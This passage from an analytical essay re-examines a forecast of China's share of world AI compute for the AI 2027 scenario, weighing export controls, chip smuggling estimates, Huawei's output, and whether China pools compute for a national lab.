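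The last reply is weaker than it looks. If a 1,000-fold increase in talent speeds up progress 25-fold, and every doubling of talent helps by the same proportion, then a fourfold increase speeds it up about 1.9-fold. The real figure is probably lower, because the AI researchers in the example are also better than the average human researcher. But even a 1.5-fold speedup would matter against a rival with 1.7 times the compute. The first reply is more convincing, and it helps explain why the lag is so short.

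All of this depends on AI progressing quickly. China's largest chip maker, SMIC, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the project doesn't expect China to replace them by 2027. It thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. China can also build power plants faster, but this helps little until it has enough chips to use the electricity. If AI begins to transform its own research only in the 2030s, the project agrees that China will be in a strong position. Under weak enforcement, it expects America's slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030.

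### Taiwan and other objections

Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's post wrote that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would upset the whole forecast. One described three possible outcomes. China and America might both lose TSMC, which would delay AI by years and remove one of America's main advantages. China might capture the factories, which this reader considered very likely, and take the lead. Or America might keep its access. Others replied that China could never capture the factories in working order, because one person could ruin the delicate machinery in an hour or two.

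The replies are persuasive, so the most important case is the one in which both sides lose TSMC. In the scenario, TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of America's AI chips in August 2027. If its factories stopped at the start of that year, the world would lose most of the year's new chips, and the world's stock would end 2027 not far above 40 million H100e. America would keep its existing chips, but China could go on adding chips from its own factories, so the ratio between the two countries would slowly move in China's favour.

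Another reader suspected that China was hiding much of its spending. Someone replied in the same thread that China was very unlikely to secretly spend more than $50 billion on AI chips in 2025 in a cost-effective way, and that smaller sums wouldn't change the overall comparison much. The project conceded that it was wrong to contrast DeepSeek's reported budget of $6 million with a "real cost" of $1.6 billion, because the first figure is the cost of training one model and the second includes the company's hardware.

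A more basic objection is that total compute may not determine who has the best model. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a commentary that RAND republished in May 2025, China can build competitive models with less compute because even American companies use only a fraction of theirs for training. China would instead fall behind in deploying AI widely and trying many approaches.

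Dean's numbers partly support this. In late 2027 OpenBrain uses only 20 percent of its compute, about 4 million H100e, for training, and DeepCent could match that with a third of its own compute. But OpenBrain uses another 35 percent for research experiments. Once AI systems are doing the research, experiments are the main bottleneck, so a shortage of compute for experiments would hurt DeepCent a lot.

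### Revised shares

The AI Futures Project has since changed its regional estimates, according to an apparently earlier version of the Europe 2031 forecast, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race. The project now estimates that America has 87 percent of the world's AI compute in 2026 and China has 11 percent. By the end of the decade, America has 84 percent and China almost 16 percent, leaving almost none for anyone else. The ratio of American to Chinese compute therefore falls from about 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The project also lowered its forecast of the world total for 2030 from 435 gigawatts, which it had projected in 2025, to 300 gigawatts.

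The AI Futures Project has also pushed back its expected date for superintelligence. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it released in July 2026, recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030. The project had expected weak export controls to let China nearly catch up by 2030, so an arrival date of 2030 makes America's compute advantage less secure than it was in *AI 2027*.

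The current Europe 2031 forecast builds on Dean's work and, like the project, has China's share rising from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. In this forecast, the total grows more slowly, to around 370 gigawatts that year, because the supply of extreme ultraviolet machines limits chip production.

Europe 2031 differs most from Dean's forecast outside America and China. Its team compiled a database of existing and announced European data centres, which would grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share rises from roughly 5 percent to 8 percent in 2028, then falls back to slightly above 5 percent. Other countries reach about 11 percent, helped by very large projects in places such as the United Arab Emirates and India. America has just under 70 percent. Much of this disagreement may be about where the chips are, because an American company can own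 or rent a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Dean would count those chips under the company.

Both sets of shares are in gigawatts, which makes them hard to compare with Dean's. Chinese chips do less computing per watt, so a share measured in power overstates China's computing capacity. Europe 2031 puts China's current share of the world's AI compute at 11.5 percent by power but only about 5 percent in H100e. If the difference in efficiency persists, 15 percent of the power in 2031 would supply only about 7 percent of the computing. If China still had 5 percent at the end of 2027 and pooled 90 percent of it for DeepCent, OpenBrain would have more than four times DeepCent's compute.

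## Do export controls, smuggling and Chinese chip production work as Dean assumed?

Dean's forecast of a 13 percent share for China assumes that America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, smugglers keep bringing in significant quantities of chips, and Chinese factories mass-produce chips about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. Dean gives no figures for the smuggling or the factories' output, so the actual amounts could differ a lot from what Dean had in mind and still fit these assumptions.

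### Export controls

America banned sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell there, most recently the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025, the month Dean's forecast came out, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. America lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

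In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which does nearly seven times as much computing as an H20. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued a rule in January allowing licences case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the compute that China had ever bought legally from foreign companies at 460,000 H100e. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so one million of them would be more than twice that amount.

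Many of these chips got only as far as Hong Kong. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

In November 2026 the Bureau tightened American controls again with a rule that stops Chinese AI developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, which the earlier controls generally allowed. The rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the rule the Bureau's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term.

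Dean was therefore right about poor enforcement for at least a year and a half. Tavenner (2026) notes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that officials had already stepped up enforcement before the November rule, but chips were still getting through. Dean's text doesn't account for Beijing turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell. China could gain 600,000 H100e by approving the imports, without any smuggling or change in American policy.

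### Smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total both from what exporters lose and from what Chinese dealers sell. The two estimates should roughly match, because each smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the exporters' side by adding up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which come to about 280,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may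 never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

To estimate from the dealers' side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, probably 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and got a median of 700,000. Combining the two approaches, with more weight on the exporters' side, gives 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

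The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for anything between 10 and 80 percent. Before any discount for false allegations, 280,000 H100e of known cases would imply a total of 350,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2.8 million at 10 percent.

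Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling on this scale significantly undermines the controls. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e over both years. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is higher mostly because Epoch AI thinks roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which count for about 2.5 H100e each.

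The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its count of dealers on CNAS's method. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. The Supermicro news alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the difference of roughly $3 billion was spent on AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 170,000 H100e. That would be a quarter of Epoch AI's total through Malaysia alone, which makes the very lowest estimates hard to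 believe.

Smuggling has been as significant as Dean assumed. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they keep that share, China will have about 3 million smuggled H100e by the end of 2027. That is slightly more than the gap of 2.5 million H100e between Dean's 13 percent and the 10.5 percent given by his rule for counting China's compute. But smugglers would have to bring in more than 2 million H100e in two years, after about 480,000 in 2025, and do it without their two largest known channels. The Supermicro case has exposed one, and in November the Commerce Department put the other, Megaspeed, on its list of restricted companies.

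### Chinese-made chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million of them, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

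SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does with the process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei could compensate with bigger chips, but these are more likely to contain a defect. It instead shrank the two pieces of silicon in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably so that more of them would work.

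SMIC has enough factory capacity to make Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, while Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 in its baseline forecast. But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before America restricted their sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

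| Ascend chips made in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory that Chinese firms can make |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggled stacks |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled stacks |

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That is probably too pessimistic for 2027, because half of this year's chips don't use high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei could make more of that kind. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, they would add up to only 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

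Dean's estimate of a three-year lag is close but slightly too short. The Ascend 950DT does about half as much computing as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Dean's assumption of "large quantities" is weaker, since Huawei's 880,000 H100e is only 3.5 percent of the 25 million he expects the whole industry to make in 2026.

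The difference is visible in individual data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site that also runs on Huawei chips and is possibly ByteDance's. It has 123,000 H100e and should reach 388,000 in 2027.

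There is also evidence that Chinese chips are more useful than these numbers suggest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to be used for training. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. The 950DT is about as fast as an H100 for running models, where memory speed often matters most. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

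Training has gone less well. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had to go back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei's chips can take over some of the everyday work and free Nvidia chips for training, which is valuable to a country short of compute, but they don't make up for a 25-fold difference in output.

### What share of the world's compute does China have?

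Published estimates run from about 5 percent to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | About 8% | Epoch AI |
| Chips that have gone to China since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI's customs data |
| Electric power of AI data centres | About 11% | Europe 2031 |
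| Chips Chinese companies use, including offshore | 14% | ChinaTalk |

The lowest figure is based mainly on what chip makers report selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the figure leaves out smuggled chips and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings the share to about 8 percent. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could put the share between 7 and 13 percent.

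The customs figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which finds that 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in America since 2022. Epoch AI can follow the chips because Taiwanese factories package nearly all of them. The method counts chips by destination rather than buyer, so it can pick up some smuggled ones. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, says China's share would be 18 percent if every chip counted equally. America's share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

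Inefficient chips inflate the power figure. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, three times the worldwide average that Dean forecasts for 2026.

The first four estimates each leave out some of the offshore compute that Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies had remote access to about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, much of it in Southeast Asia. The largest part is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Adding 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips and the legal and smuggled imports brings the total to 2.8 million, or 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute Chinese models need, is nearly the same.

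ChinaTalk's total is the closest to what Dean counted, because his 13 percent is also a share of use and includes offshore compute. Epoch AI's figures also add up to 13 percent, with 8 percent inside China and 5 percent offshore. Dean was roughly right about the total but wrong about its composition. He had the big four alone owning 8 to 9 percent of the world's compute, whereas all Chinese companies together legally owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

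The strict version of Dean's threshold would lower China's share, because the H20 and most chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals score below 4,000. By ChinaTalk's counts, these chips make up about 380,000 of the 1.8 million H100e inside China, or about a fifth.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, about what one H100 does with 16-bit numbers. If the government's figure is also for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to both ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates for chips inside China.

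### DeepCent with 8 percent

China's government can direct some of this compute more easily than the rest. It could order ByteDance to use its Malaysian cluster for a national project, but the American company that runs the cluster could cut off access, and the November rule gives America a legal basis for making it do so. Political control is a bigger problem than the delay in sending data back and forth. As another reader noted, all the chips in a training run can be in the same overseas building, so ChinaTalk seems wrong to cite the delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use offshore chips for large training runs.

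For a project like DeepCent, the 8 percent inside China is therefore a better starting point than 13. If China still has 8 percent at the end of 2027, OpenBrain's 20 percent gives it these advantages:

| Portion of its compute that China pools | DeepCent's share of the world's compute | OpenBrain's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2% | 2.8 to 1 | 10 months |
| 50% | 4% | 5 to 1 | 16 months |
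| 20%, as in 2024 | 1.6% | 12.5 to 1 | 25 months |

At 90 percent pooling, leaving out offshore compute doubles the lag from the 5 months that Dean's 13 percent gives.

Even 8 percent may be hard to maintain. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate and whom Dean thanks in the forecast, expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, or about 800,000 H100e if a B300 counts the same as a B200. He expected about 60 percent to come from legal H200 imports, 25 percent from Huawei, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally. But Beijing held up the H200s, and Huawei seems on course to make more than Grunewald expected China to get from all sources combined.

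China would add roughly 1.6 million H100e in 2026 if it gets Huawei's 880,000, about 200,000 from other Chinese chip makers, and as many smuggled chips as in 2025. It would then end the year with about 3.3 million H100e inside the country. If the industry has sold 50 million by then, China's share would be just under 7 percent. Releasing the H200s in Hong Kong would bring it back to 8 percent.

Stricter export controls could widen America's lead further. Rhodium Group expects America to have about 6 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use at home and offshore, almost exactly the ratio Dean forecast. If America strictly enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio doubles to 12. If America has 75 percent of the world's compute, as Dean forecast, China would then have about 6 percent. If China pooled 90 percent of that, OpenBrain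 would have 3.6 times as much compute as DeepCent, which would lag by about a year. Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between strict enforcement and a deal with China more likely, partly because Washington worries about retaliation.

### Is China pooling its compute?

Public evidence indicates that Chinese companies are still building data centres separately, whereas in the *AI 2027* scenario the companies around DeepCent use almost half of China's compute by the end of 2026. DeepSeek plans its own data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, filled with Huawei chips, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. It may begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt would supply less than 500,000 H100e, a quarter of what DeepCent's zone has in the scenario in February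 2027. The possible ByteDance site is also in Ulanqab, and the H200s that Beijing let in went to several internet companies.

The government does influence where companies build data centres. Its Eastern Data, Western Compute programme moves them to regions with cheap electricity, which is why so many are in Inner Mongolia. China has also connected computing sites in 40 cities through an experimental network that supposedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl. If that figure holds for large training runs, which is doubtful, pooling compute would be technically easier than Dean's critics might expect. But companies that share a network still decide what to run on their own chips.

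A secret project could exist, but one that used half the country's compute would be hard to hide while the country's best-known labs were short of chips. Without more pooling than in 2024, DeepCent's real counterpart would be in the bottom row of the table, about two years behind OpenBrain in compute.
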